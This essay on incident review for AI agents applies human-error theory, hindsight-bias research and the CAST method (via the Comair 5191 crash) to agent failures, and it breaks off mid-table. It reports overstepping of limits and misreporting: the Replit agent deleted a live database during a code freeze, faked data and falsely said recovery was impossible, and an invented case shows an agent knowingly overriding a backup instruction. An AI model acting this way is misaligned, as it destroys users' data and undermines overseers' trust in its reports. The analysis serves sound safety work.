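# Tracing AI agent incidents to how the task was understood

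## What an incident review asks, and how an agent can misread a task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, run databases and answer mail. Sometimes an agent does damage, such as deleting records that a business needs or changing a system that nobody asked it to touch. An incident review is the inquiry that follows. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the main goal of such analysis is to prevent future incidents. For a single event, that means reconstructing what happened and why.

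An incident review asks what happened and why. What happened is usually easier to establish, because the software around the agent keeps a log, and the last action before the harm appears near the end of it. Why it happened is harder, because that action may have been a sensible way to do the job the agent thought it had. For example, an agent that deletes a table because it believed the data was made up went wrong well before it issued the command. The error was in its construal, which is its understanding of what it was asked to do, what it was allowed to touch, and what it was dealing with when it acted. Reviewers who stop at the command will tend to recommend blocking it, but if they trace the error back to the construal, they can ask what led the agent to read the task that way.

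A construal is a hypothesis about which reading of the task best explains an agent's behaviour. None of this assumes that the agent has a human-like mind. Similarly, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent's "cognitive errors" only as a category for analysis.

### How an agent comes to act

An agent's understanding of its task comes from its training and from text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, a message about permissions (which folders the agent may write to, whether it can reach the network, when it must ask before running a command), any instructions the user keeps on file, and a short message about the environment. The user's request comes last. The model then produces either a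 final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. The software runs any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. There can be hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply. Along the way, the model writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out what to do next.

The environment message in Bolin's example gives only the working directory and the type of command shell. The agent has to learn from someone's instructions, or from the output of its own commands, whether a database it connects to is the live one or a copy. The permissions message describes limits on the command tool that Codex supplies, while tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

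A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation so far with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. An instruction like "delete nothing until the backup has run" might be lost in the process. The list now includes an encrypted item, so a reviewer outside OpenAI can't check by reading the list whether the instruction was kept.

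The reasoning trace is often the best place to find out how an agent understood its task, but it is not conclusive evidence. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. The Codex log entry that Bolin prints contains a readable summary and further content that is encrypted.

### Slips, mistakes and broken rules

Reviewers need to distinguish slips from mistakes, as psychologists did long before there were AI agents. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, retells an example from a book by James Reason, a psychologist influential in the modern study of error. In the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food. He opened a tin of cat food and spooned some of it into the teapot. Reason calls this a slip, because his plans for the tea and the cat were fine but he carried them out wrongly. In a mistake,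 the actions follow the plan exactly, but the plan itself is inadequate. He considers mistakes much harder to detect, partly because people can disagree about what the right plan would have been.

Two medical examples from *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) show why the difference between slips and mistakes matters. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and will probably notice the misplaced decimal point on a second look. A junior doctor who fails to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjustment, has made a mistake. Rereading the prescription wouldn't reveal the error to the junior doctor, because it matches what the doctor meant to write.

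We can apply this to agents by asking whether the final action would have been acceptable if the agent's understanding of the task had been correct. If so, the fault lies in that understanding. The junior doctor's dose would have been fine for a patient with healthy kidneys, so the fault lies in how the doctor understood the case. The tenfold overdose would have been wrong even given how the physician understood the patient, so a misunderstanding of the case doesn't explain it.

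HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the word "violation" for a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, and notes that most violations are well-meaning attempts to get the job done. One accident can involve both an unintended error and a violation. In Darby's account of Chernobyl, taken from Reason, an unintended slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then deliberately continued their experiment in breach of safe procedure. HSE also warns that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations. Reviewers could make the same error with agents, because an agent that never received a rule, or lost it when the software compacted the session, can leave a list of commands that looks exactly like that of an agent that ignored the rule.

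### Five things an agent can misread

"The agent misunderstood" is too vague to act on. It helps to say which part of the task the agent got wrong, and there are five candidates:

1. The goal is the result that the user wants.
2. The scope is the set of objects that the request covers, such as particular files, tables or accounts.
3. The authority is what the agent has permission to do, and whose permission counts.
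4. The situation is what kind of setting the agent is working in: a test or live operation, a copy or the original.
5. A standing limit is a restriction that somebody gave earlier and that still applies.

Authority and standing limits are easy to confuse because both concern what the agent may do. An agent misreads its authority when it assumes a permission that nobody gave, and it misreads a standing limit when it stops treating a stated restriction as in force.

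An invented case shows how much the choice matters. An online shop has a database table called `orders_test`. It originally held only made-up orders, but some months ago the shop connected a real checkout page to it, and it now holds real orders too. A developer types "clean up the test data". A few minutes later the agent runs `DROP TABLE orders_test;`, which deletes the table and everything in it. Here are seven versions of what happened before that command.

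| Where the fault lies | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The developer wanted to remove the made-up orders and keep the table. The agent took "clean up" to mean getting rid of the table. | Have the agent state the end result it is working towards before it deletes anything. |
| Scope | The developer wanted to delete the shop's test tables, which no longer included this one. The agent chose its targets by the ending of their names. | Rename the table, and keep a list of the tables that count as test data. |
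| Authority | The developer did want the table gone, but the shop's finance manager has to approve any deletion of orders. The agent treated the developer's request as approval enough. | Add an approval step that only the finance manager can complete. |
| Situation | The developer wanted to delete the table from a practice copy of the database. The agent took the live database for the copy. | Give the copy a separate login, and put "live" or "copy" in the environment message. |
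| Standing limit | The developer wanted the table gone, but only after that night's backup, and had said so in the morning. The instruction dropped out when the software compacted the session. | Keep such limits in a file that the software sends again after every compaction. |
| Execution slip | The agent correctly planned to delete `orders_test_old` and left off the last four characters. | Have the software check each deletion against the agent's stated plan. |
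| Knowing violation | The backup instruction was still in the prompt. The agent repeated it in its reasoning trace and deleted the table anyway, to finish the job. | Withhold the power to delete until the backup exists, and take the behaviour up with the model's developer. |

In the first five rows, the command would have been fine if the agent had been right about the task. In the last two, the agent was right about the task but the command was still wrong. So the working test separates misreadings from everything else, but it can't tell a slip from a violation. To do that, reviewers also need to ask whether the action went as planned, which is the other question Reason uses to sort errors. It didn't when the agent dropped four characters, but it did when the agent overrode the backup instruction.

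A repair for one kind of incident often doesn't work for another. Renaming the table won't restore an instruction lost in compaction, and repeating the instruction won't stop an agent that had it and went ahead. To tell which row an incident belongs in, reviewers need the request, the permissions in force at the time and the text in the agent's prompt, as well as the list of commands. For the authority row, they also need some record of who at the shop could approve what. Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations to preserve much the same material, including changes to task specifications or permissions and how people approve actions.

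Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. An agent that takes `orders_test` for a test table has arguably misread both the scope and the situation. HSE acknowledges that some human errors don't fit a single category either, and that errors with several causes may need several remedies. Finding that an agent misread the task also doesn't excuse what it did. If one quick query would have shown that the database was live, the reviewers should ask why the agent didn't run it.

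### Knowing how it ended

Every row of that table depends on what the agent could see before the deletion, and people who already know about the deletion judge that poorly. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they see it as more predictable than it was.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account, while others were also told that one of the four outcomes was the true one. Students who were not told an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across this and three other stories. In all 24, students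 who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told that the British won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among students told that the Gurkhas won. People asked to set the ending aside still overestimated what they would have known without it.

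FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one later successful replication of Fischhoff's work, from 2021 with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff's uniformly positive results probably overstate how consistent the effect is. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, and warning people about it does little to reduce it, so it would be rash for reviewers to assume they are immune.

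In the shop example, suppose an early query had returned one row with yesterday's date and a real street address. After the loss, that row looks like an obvious warning, but at the time it was one line among thousands. Reviewers of agent incidents have an advantage over investigators of human accidents because the text that went into the model can be kept. With a complete log, they can read the prompt as it stood just before the deletion and judge the command against it. The advantage is smaller when compaction has left an encrypted item in the prompt.

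The size of the loss also distorts judgment. Circumstances largely determine how much harm an error does, but Reason describes a "false symmetry" that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to see between an error's causes and its effects, so that they assume a fatal accident must have had a monumental blunder behind it. If `orders_test` had held only made-up orders, the same careless reading of its name would have done no harm, and nobody would have held a review.

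### The dispute over a single root cause

Many organisations call their reviews "root cause analysis", and the singular "cause" has drawn a lot of criticism, especially in medicine. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that there were two lenses in the operating room, that an assistant had brought in the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

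Peerally and colleagues think root cause analysis has promise but that hospitals have applied it badly. They partly blame the name, which implies that there is one cause to find. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that no single fault is "the" cause of a serious failure in a complex system, because such failures need several faults at once. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of the literature on mental health services, cites authors who value root cause analysis as a systematic procedure that staff do not find threatening, as well as critics who say it oversimplifies.

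The dispute over "root cause analysis" is partly about words, since many investigators list several causes under that heading. But the critics are right to object to the singular "cause". In the version of the deleted-table case where the backup instruction was lost, the agent misread a standing limit, its login could delete live tables, the shop had no recent backup, and the software had compacted the session without keeping the instruction. Each of these is a contributing factor, a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Placing the fault in the construal means that the agent's reading of the task is one of these factors and that the final command followed reasonably from that reading. The other factors still need attention, which is also the premise of CAST, an accident analysis method that looks for failures of control across a whole system.

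The shop should probably take away the agent's power to delete tables, so that all seven versions of the story would end harmlessly. But it would still need to find out how the agent understood the task, because an agent that can't delete tables but still mistakes the live database for a copy can overwrite every price in the shop. Cook argues that measures aimed at the end of the chain of events do little to prevent further accidents, since the exact combination of faults was unlikely to recur anyway.

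## The Comair 5191 wrong-runway accident and the CAST method

The Comair flight 5191 accident is a good illustration of CAST because two qualified pilots carried out a largely normal takeoff on a runway they had mistaken for another.

### The accident

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a controller at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, told the crew of flight 5191 to taxi to runway 22. They turned onto runway 26 instead and accelerated. The plane ran off the end, hit an earth bank and then a tree, and caught fire. Of the 50 people on board, only the first officer survived.

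The two runways started close together but differed in length and use. Runway 22 was 7,003 feet long and runway 26 was 3,501 feet, according to *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash. Airliners used runway 22. Runway 26 was for daytime flying only, mainly by private and other non-airline aircraft. At its weight that morning, the plane needed a run of at least 3,744 feet to take off, according to *A STAMP Analysis of the Lex Comair 5191 Accident* (Nelson, 2008).

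The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the crew's actions almost second by second. The captain stopped for about 50 seconds at the line where planes wait before entering runway 26. The first officer welcomed the passengers, finished a checklist and told the tower they were ready. Neither he nor the air traffic controller mentioned a runway number. Eleven seconds after the engines powered up, the first officer remarked that it was "weird with no lights", and the captain said "yeah". Fifteen seconds later the captain called for liftoff, several knots too early, and said "whoa".

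The crew had other clues. A runway's number is its approximate compass heading with the last digit dropped. The pilots had set the markers on their heading displays to 227 degrees, the correct heading for runway 22, but the plane was pointing at 266. A sign for runway 26 also stood near the waiting line.

The NTSB judged these cues adequate. It gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use them during taxi and to check before takeoff that the plane was on the correct runway. The contributing factors it named were the pilots' off-topic conversation while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. When the NTSB (2007) announced the result, its chairman said the accident "was caused by poor human performance".

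The NTSB also found that both pilots believed they were on runway 22. Their takeoff would have been fine on that runway, so by the working test for misreadings, the fault lay in how they understood the situation. They also committed a violation, because their 40-second conversation broke federal rules. But the probable cause doesn't explain how two experienced pilots mistook which runway they were on. Nelson reports that colleagues had described the crew to investigators in phrases like "by the book".

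### The five steps of CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP as an alternative to explaining accidents as chains of failures. Her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* illustrates such a chain with a tank in which water gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank may explode under pressure. That model does not fit the Lexington accident well, because no part of the plane broke. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people, organisations and software responsible for keeping a system within safe limits did not do so.

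CAST applies this idea after an accident. Leveson set out the method in her *CAST Handbook* (2019), and Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* condenses the Handbook into five steps. Nelson's study of the Lexington accident predates the Handbook, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the study to teach the method.

Analysts first assemble the facts. They define the system and the loss, name the hazard, state the safety constraint that would have prevented it, and list the events without drawing conclusions. At Lexington the hazard was a plane operating on the wrong runway or taxiway. Henderson warns that "should have", "could have" and "if only" are signs of hindsight bias. Instead of writing "The pilots should have read the sign", an analyst would write "The sign was low and to the left, and the plane stood near it for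 50 seconds", which leaves open why the pilots didn't take the sign in. Analysts also list such questions at this step. Those in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes include why nobody told the crew about construction at the airport and why the tower didn't notice the plane in the wrong place.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. In STAMP, a "controller" is anyone or anything that directs something else, so the pilots are controllers of the plane. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes start with the physical events, add whoever directly controlled them, and then add other controllers only when needed to explain a control failure already found. Nelson's diagram has ten boxes, including the crew, Comair, the tower, the airport authority, the chart supplier and several parts of the FAA. He also marked where feedback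 was missing.

In the third step, the analysts examine each controller in turn, recording its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances, and the flaws in its process model. A process model consists of a controller's beliefs about what state the thing it controls is in, how that thing works and how to act on it. (STAMP analysts often say "mental model" when the controller is a person.) The analysts then explain why the controller's actions seemed right at the time.

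#### The crew

The crew thought they were at runway 22 partly because the view from runway 26 looked similar. In Nelson's reconstruction, until a week before the accident, a pilot waiting at runway 22 would have seen darkness across the runway and, slightly to the left, a short row of red lights marking the runway's end. On the morning of the accident, a pilot waiting at runway 26 saw darkness and a short row of red lights in nearly the same place, but these were on construction barricades. The blue taxiway lights that used to shine beyond runway 26 were gone.

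The two runways also looked alike during the takeoff roll. Both were paved 150 feet wide, although painted lines narrowed the usable part of runway 26 to 75 feet. Each met another runway at a rise about 1,500 feet along, and the pilots could not have seen the far end of either at the start of takeoff.

The lack of lights, which might have alarmed another crew, fitted what this crew expected. The first officer had landed at Lexington two nights earlier, when most of the lights along one side of runway 22 were out, and he had told the captain that lights were out "all over the place". The crew's paperwork also listed several lighting failures, including runway 22's centre-line lights.

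The compass heading would have shown that the plane was on the wrong runway, but Comair had no procedure for checking it against the runway heading. Older instruments drifted, so pilots had to reset them to the runway heading before each takeoff, which also confirmed that they were on the right runway. Modern instruments correct themselves, and many crews had stopped comparing the two headings.

Some of this is inference, because the captain died and Nelson reconstructed the view from the waiting line using an airport signage plan and his own experience of flying there. The cockpit recording and the heading markers are good evidence that the pilots thought they were on runway 22, but they can't establish whether any lights misled the captain, or which ones.

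#### The airport and the tower

The route to runway 22 had changed a week earlier, near the end of a five-year construction project. In June, the day before a deadline for changes to the published airport diagram, an FAA district office rejected a construction plan it had previously approved. It objected that runway 22 would temporarily be longer than its published length. Airport staff, FAA officials and contractors met at short notice to revise the plan, with no pilot present. According to Nelson, they renamed taxiway A5 as A, the name of the familiar taxiway, because pilots would recognise it. After the last stretch of the old taxiway A closed, pilots had to make a 70-degree left turn across runway 26 to reach runway 22, instead of the earlier slight left. An instruction to take taxiway A to runway 22 was correct both before and after the change, so pilots could not tell from it that the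 route was different.

In August 2005 the FAA told its managers, by word of mouth, that separate people should handle radar and the traffic on and around the runways. Managers also had written instructions to stay within budget. Lexington's tower manager had 19 controllers, which he considered too few for a 24-hour operation, and an overtime budget that would cover about 35 night shifts a year. He asked by email for more money or staff in January and April 2006, and meanwhile kept one controller on at night. More senior managers relied mainly on what they heard at quarterly meetings, and were surprised to learn after the crash that Lexington routinely combined the two jobs. In the three minutes before the takeoff, the lone controller had 24 radio exchanges about radar traffic and three about traffic at the airport.

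Other people were also working from wrong beliefs that had seemed reasonable to them:

| Who | Mistaken belief | Why it seemed right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | The plane had reached runway 22. | He hadn't heard of any pilots getting confused there, and from the tower the starts of the two runways seemed to overlap. | He cleared the takeoff while the plane stood at runway 26. |
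| Comair | The tower's recorded broadcast would give pilots every local notice. | Crews normally got local notices that way. | The crew's paperwork left out the closure of part of taxiway A, although the airport had faxed the notice to Comair. The broadcast left it out too. |
| Jeppesen, the chart supplier | Its software alerted staff to every update from the FAA. | Nobody there knew that the program reported only updates that arrived in business hours. | The crew had an outdated chart, as did pilots at six other airports. |
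| Airport authority | Pilots would speak up if the new route confused them. | Nobody had, and the last three FAA inspections had found full compliance. | The airport put up only the minimum signs. |

Jeppesen's software worked exactly as its programmers had designed it. A search for a broken part would have found nothing wrong with it.

#### The whole system and the repairs

In the fourth step, the analysts look for weaknesses that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication, money pressures and changes over time. At Lexington, the airport, its charts and the wording of instructions no longer matched each other. Each organisation also relied on others to pass on the news. The district office relied on the notices, Comair on the broadcast, and the airport on complaints from pilots. Pilots had been confused that week, and one told investigators that he and his captain "were totally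 surprised" to find the old taxiway closed. But they had no effective way to tell the airport, and the volunteer post that should have linked it to the pilots' union was vacant.

Nelson also blames Comair, which was in bankruptcy and demanding pay cuts, for the stress that he thinks prompted the pilots' conversation. This is the weakest part of his analysis, because the conversation was about hiring at other airlines, which fits his explanation but could also have been ordinary shop talk.

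The last step is to recommend changes, assign responsibility for them and set up feedback on whether they work. After the crash, the airport blocked runway 26 with a large lighted X, the FAA paid for a second air traffic controller, and Jeppesen fixed its software. The FAA also began sending local notices through its national system. Nelson objects that these changes dealt only with the gaps the crash had exposed and didn't add the missing feedback channels. He thinks the change to notices made one problem worse by giving pilots even more to decode. The crew of flight 5191 already had two and a half pages of Lexington notices, written in capital letters and abbreviations dating from the teletypes of the 1920s.

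He also found a lesson that the FAA had failed to pass on. In 1989 two airliners took off from a closed runway at an airport with a similar layout. The FAA responded by adding an extra sign there and painting a red line that led past the closed runway. Nobody suggested either measure at Lexington, perhaps because the idea had gone unnoticed in an NTSB database.

### What the probable cause leaves out

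The probable-cause statement cites two pilots and an FAA rule. It omits the renamed taxiway, the outdated chart, the missing notice and the tower's budget. The NTSB did record the outdated chart, the missing notice and the breach of the staffing instruction among its 28 findings, but gave them much less weight.

The NTSB could not determine whether having only one air traffic controller on duty contributed to the accident. It found that he had turned to an administrative task that could have waited, whereas Nelson attributes the controller's inattention to workload and fatigue. A second person in the tower might have been watching the runway, though there is no way to know.

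The two accounts conflict directly on the missing notice. The NTSB concluded that it was not a factor, because the pilots didn't need it to find their way. Two other airliners had taken off from runway 22 within the previous few minutes, which supports that view, but Nelson reports that both crews also had moments of confusion about where they were. The NTSB showed that the pilots could have reached runway 22 without the notice. To rule the notice out as a contributing factor, it would also have to show that a crew warned about the new turn would have been just as likely to miss it.

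The two accounts lead to different recommendations. The NTSB favoured having pilots confirm their runway before entering it, and having air traffic controllers withhold takeoff clearance until a plane has crossed every other runway on its route. These checks can catch a pilot's false belief about which runway they are on, whatever caused it, while Nelson's recommendations would make that belief less likely to arise. Both sets of changes are worth making, but the NTSB's should probably come first because they don't depend on knowing which of Nelson's factors mattered.

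### Objections to CAST

An obvious objection is the cost, since few companies would investigate ten organisations over a deleted table. The blog post *Root Cause Analysis*, on Entropic Thoughts, calls the Handbook the best book on accident analysis its author knows, but warns that it is a long read. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) describes systems-based methods as "orders of magnitude less expensive", but that claim is about safety engineering in general.

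A trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides more direct evidence. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory*, ran two seminars and two workshops for its staff. Small groups applied CAST to two real events, and participants noted that most of their findings were missing from the official investigations. So people can learn the basics fairly quickly. But the participants had an expert on hand, and the researchers concluded that reading alone would not make anyone proficient. They also didn't test whether acting on the extra findings would prevent anything. For a minor agent incident, it seems sensible to use only the questions from the third step.

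A second worry is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Nelson was a Comair pilot who did safety work for the pilots' union, and his thesis relies heavily on the union's submission to the NTSB. His summary of the crew's inadequate actions omits their off-topic conversation, which the MIT OpenCourseWare version of the same list includes. The choice of method matters too. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) lists STAMP with CAST as one of four widely used systems methods. Another is FRAM, which looks at how ordinary variations in performance combine to produce an accident. *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the functional resonance accident model* applies it to this crash.

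CAST's defenders can reply that its fixed headings make such differences easy to spot, as they did with the conversation. They can also recommend using teams, since Thomas and colleagues got the most consistent results in the nuclear trial from groups of about four or more. Neither reply removes the problem. A company reviewing its own agent also has an interest in where the analysis places the fault.

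The most serious objection to CAST is that it has no test of causation. It can show that the tower was short of staff and that this made a lapse easier to understand, but it can't show that the plane would have stopped if two people had been on duty. The NTSB couldn't show this either, and its probable cause is also a judgment. Supporters can answer that CAST is meant to find weaknesses worth fixing, and a tower with too few people at night is dangerous whether or not that mattered on 27 August. That is a good reason to fix the staffing, but it isn't evidence that the staffing caused the crash. With an AI agent, investigators can sometimes test causation by rerunning a session with one condition changed.

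Finally, analysts have to decide how far to extend the investigation. Nelson criticises chain-of-events investigations for choosing an arbitrary stopping point, yet his own diagram stops at the FAA, even though he mentions its budget battles with Congress. The boundary can be very wide. MIT PSAS, a collection of work on these methods, includes a May 2025 thesis that applies CAST to suicide and substance abuse among sailors during a US Navy ship's overhaul. Under CAST, analysts must state the boundary at the start and add controllers only where they help explain a failure. This lets others criticise the boundary, though analysts still have to choose it. In an agent incident, the boundary may also depend on access, because a company that uses an agent usually can't inspect how the developer trained it.

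### Where a misread task fits

Henderson notes that STAMP treats software, people and organisations as causes in the same way, so a coding agent can have its own box in the control structure, just as the crew did. Leveson names software and autonomy as sources of new kinds of loss. Ezell and colleagues have proposed a framework for agent incidents that draws on systems safety. It divides causes into those in the system, the context and the agent's cognition. The last group includes misunderstanding a user's request.

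Within the agent's box, a misreading belongs naturally in the process model. Suppose an agent mistakes a live database for a copy. Its commands make sense given that belief, much as the takeoff made sense given the belief that this was runway 22. The next step in CAST is to find out what feedback the agent had about the database and why it didn't correct the belief. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguish between information that was available and information that people could observe. The heading was displayed in the cockpit throughout, just as the real street address was in the query results in the `orders_test` case.

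The idea of a process model fits a misread situation well and a misread scope fairly well, since both concern what the agent is acting on. It fits the goal, authority and standing limits less well. A process model describes the controlled system, but an agent could understand a database perfectly and still be wrong about what the user wants done with it. The Lexington crew were never confused about their goal, and they lacked clearance to use runway 26 only because they were in the wrong place.

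The tower manager is a closer parallel. He took the instruction to have two people on duty as a preference, but his superiors meant it as a requirement. Nelson lists this under "mental model flaws", along with the crew's belief about the runway. The manager, however, was wrong about his orders, since he knew how many people were in his tower.

Reviewers can extend the process model in the same way, but they should record beliefs about the task separately from beliefs about the system, because different information corrects them. An agent can query a database to find out whether it is live, but no query will reveal that the finance manager has to approve deletions if nobody has recorded that rule in the database. That information has to come from the people above the agent in the control structure, as the tower manager's staffing instruction finally did in writing after the crash.

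## The Replit code-freeze deletion and just-culture review

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no more changes. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, which programmers call "vibe coding". Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was posting about the project on X, so the deletion set off a public argument about whether to blame him, Replit or the agent. Safety researchers have methods for handling such questions, called "just culture", but they designed them for human operators.

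### The freeze and the deletion

Lemkin was building a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on the eighth day he complained that the agent was "lying and being deceptive all day" and hiding bugs behind fake data. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should stop changing the software. When he returned to the project, the records were gone.

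Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces parts of the exchange that followed. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the whole database without permission during a "code and action freeze". The agent said that it had, and that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It acknowledged an instruction that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions, it gave them 95 out of 100.

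The agent falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted on 19 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1152*, notes that the false claim delayed recovery, but still lists "significant data loss" as a result of the incident.

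Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July. He confirmed that during development work the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database, and called this "unacceptable". Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a planning mode, in which users could discuss a project without the agent changing anything. NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Neither the database entry nor SaaStr's later account cites a postmortem.

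### Misread, forgotten or overridden

There are at least three possible explanations for why the agent broke the freeze. It may have misread the instruction, since a "code freeze" ordinarily concerns code and a database command could seem to fall outside it. That is harder to believe if the words "NO MORE CHANGES" were in its prompt. Alternatively, the instruction may have been missing from the prompt, since Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on the project and the software could have dropped it while shortening a long session. Or the agent may have had the instruction in its prompt and knowingly violated it.

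The agent may also have mistaken the live database for an empty development copy, which would have made overwriting it look harmless. It wrote that it had run the commands after its queries came back empty. That mistake would explain the scale of the damage but not why the agent broke the freeze, which ruled out all changes.

There isn't enough public information to settle which explanation is right. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Even the number of warnings about the freeze is uncertain. SaaStr reports eleven, in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin saying he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but places the remark after his complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people.

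The record does establish that the agent could reach live data during development work and that the freeze depended entirely on its compliance. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one. This repeat violation makes it less likely that the first was a chance lapse, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

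The best-documented misreading in the incident is the user's. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be ... the same single database," SaaStr admits. Lemkin had a false picture of the system he was directing, much as the Lexington controller did when he cleared a plane standing at the wrong runway. Replit's current documentation describes the two databases as separate, but the agent may still get this wrong. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's user forum about a different app, a customer complains that the agent kept saying the two were one database. This is a single complaint, but it describes the opposite of Lemkin's mistake, treating separate databases as one.

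### The agent's confession as evidence

The agent's statement that it had "violated explicit instructions" is weak evidence that it overrode the freeze. In his question, Lemkin had already accused it of acting without permission during the freeze. A model asked to explain itself produces text that fits the conversation so far, which may not match what led to the earlier command. If the software had dropped the freeze from the prompt before the deletion, Lemkin's question would have put it back, and the agent could have written the same apology.

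The agent's claim about recovery shows how unreliable its statements were at that point. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known what the options were. Masad favoured the second explanation, saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". But The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described how to roll back database changes. On either explanation, the agent confidently made a claim it had no good grounds for.

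Reviewers can still use a confession for leads. They could check the agent's claim about empty queries against the session log, though not its statement that it "panicked". Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than its later apology. When Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Replit incident in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they had a program inspect the database for damage because agents misreport what they have done.

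### Four ways to judge an operator

Human operators give unreliable accounts too, often because they are afraid. A nurse who expects to lose her job over a wrong dose may not report it, so the hospital can't learn from the error. Just culture aims to get honest reports by separating mistakes from recklessness, so staff know beforehand what they can safely admit.

James Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* sets out a sequence of questions for deciding whether a person is to blame for an unsafe act. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? Were they impaired by drugs or illness? Did they knowingly break a safe procedure, and was that procedure available, workable and correct? Would a comparable person have done the same? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? The question about a comparable person is the substitution test, which Reason took from the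 aviation researcher Neil Johnston. Reviewers imagine someone with similar training and experience in the same position, who knows only what the operator knew at the time. If that person would probably have acted the same way, blaming the operator is pointless and the reviewers should examine the conditions.

David Marx, whose version of just culture spread through American hospitals, sorts behaviour into three kinds. Human error is an inadvertent slip or lapse, and the manager should console the person. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose risk the person doesn't recognise or wrongly believes is justified, and the manager should coach them. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and Marx allows punishment for it.

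Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, doubts that managers can draw these lines fairly, since much depends on who draws them. He starts from local rationality, the principle that an action made sense to whoever took it, given what they knew and wanted at the time. Analysts using CAST look for the same kind of explanation when they ask why a controller's actions seemed right. Dekker also proposes a restorative just culture, in which reviewers ask whom the event hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke and what they deserve.

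Software companies turned these ideas into the blameless postmortem, a written review based on the assumption that people acted in good faith on the information they had. John Allspaw popularised it at the online marketplace Etsy. The review can record who did what, but its purpose is to find changes to the system, not to assign fault.

Applied to the Replit incident, the four approaches lead to different questions and judgments:

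| Approach | Lemkin | Replit | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's questions | He meant no harm, and many non-programmers would have assumed that test data and live data were separate. | Rival platforms couldn't enforce a freeze either, but professional developers routinely keep live databases apart. | Reviewers can put other models in the same position and count the deletions. |
| Marx's three kinds of behaviour | At-risk, since he left real records within reach of an agent that had already faked data. | At-risk or reckless, depending on whether anyone there had recognised the danger beforehand. | Unknown without the prompt and the reasoning trace. |
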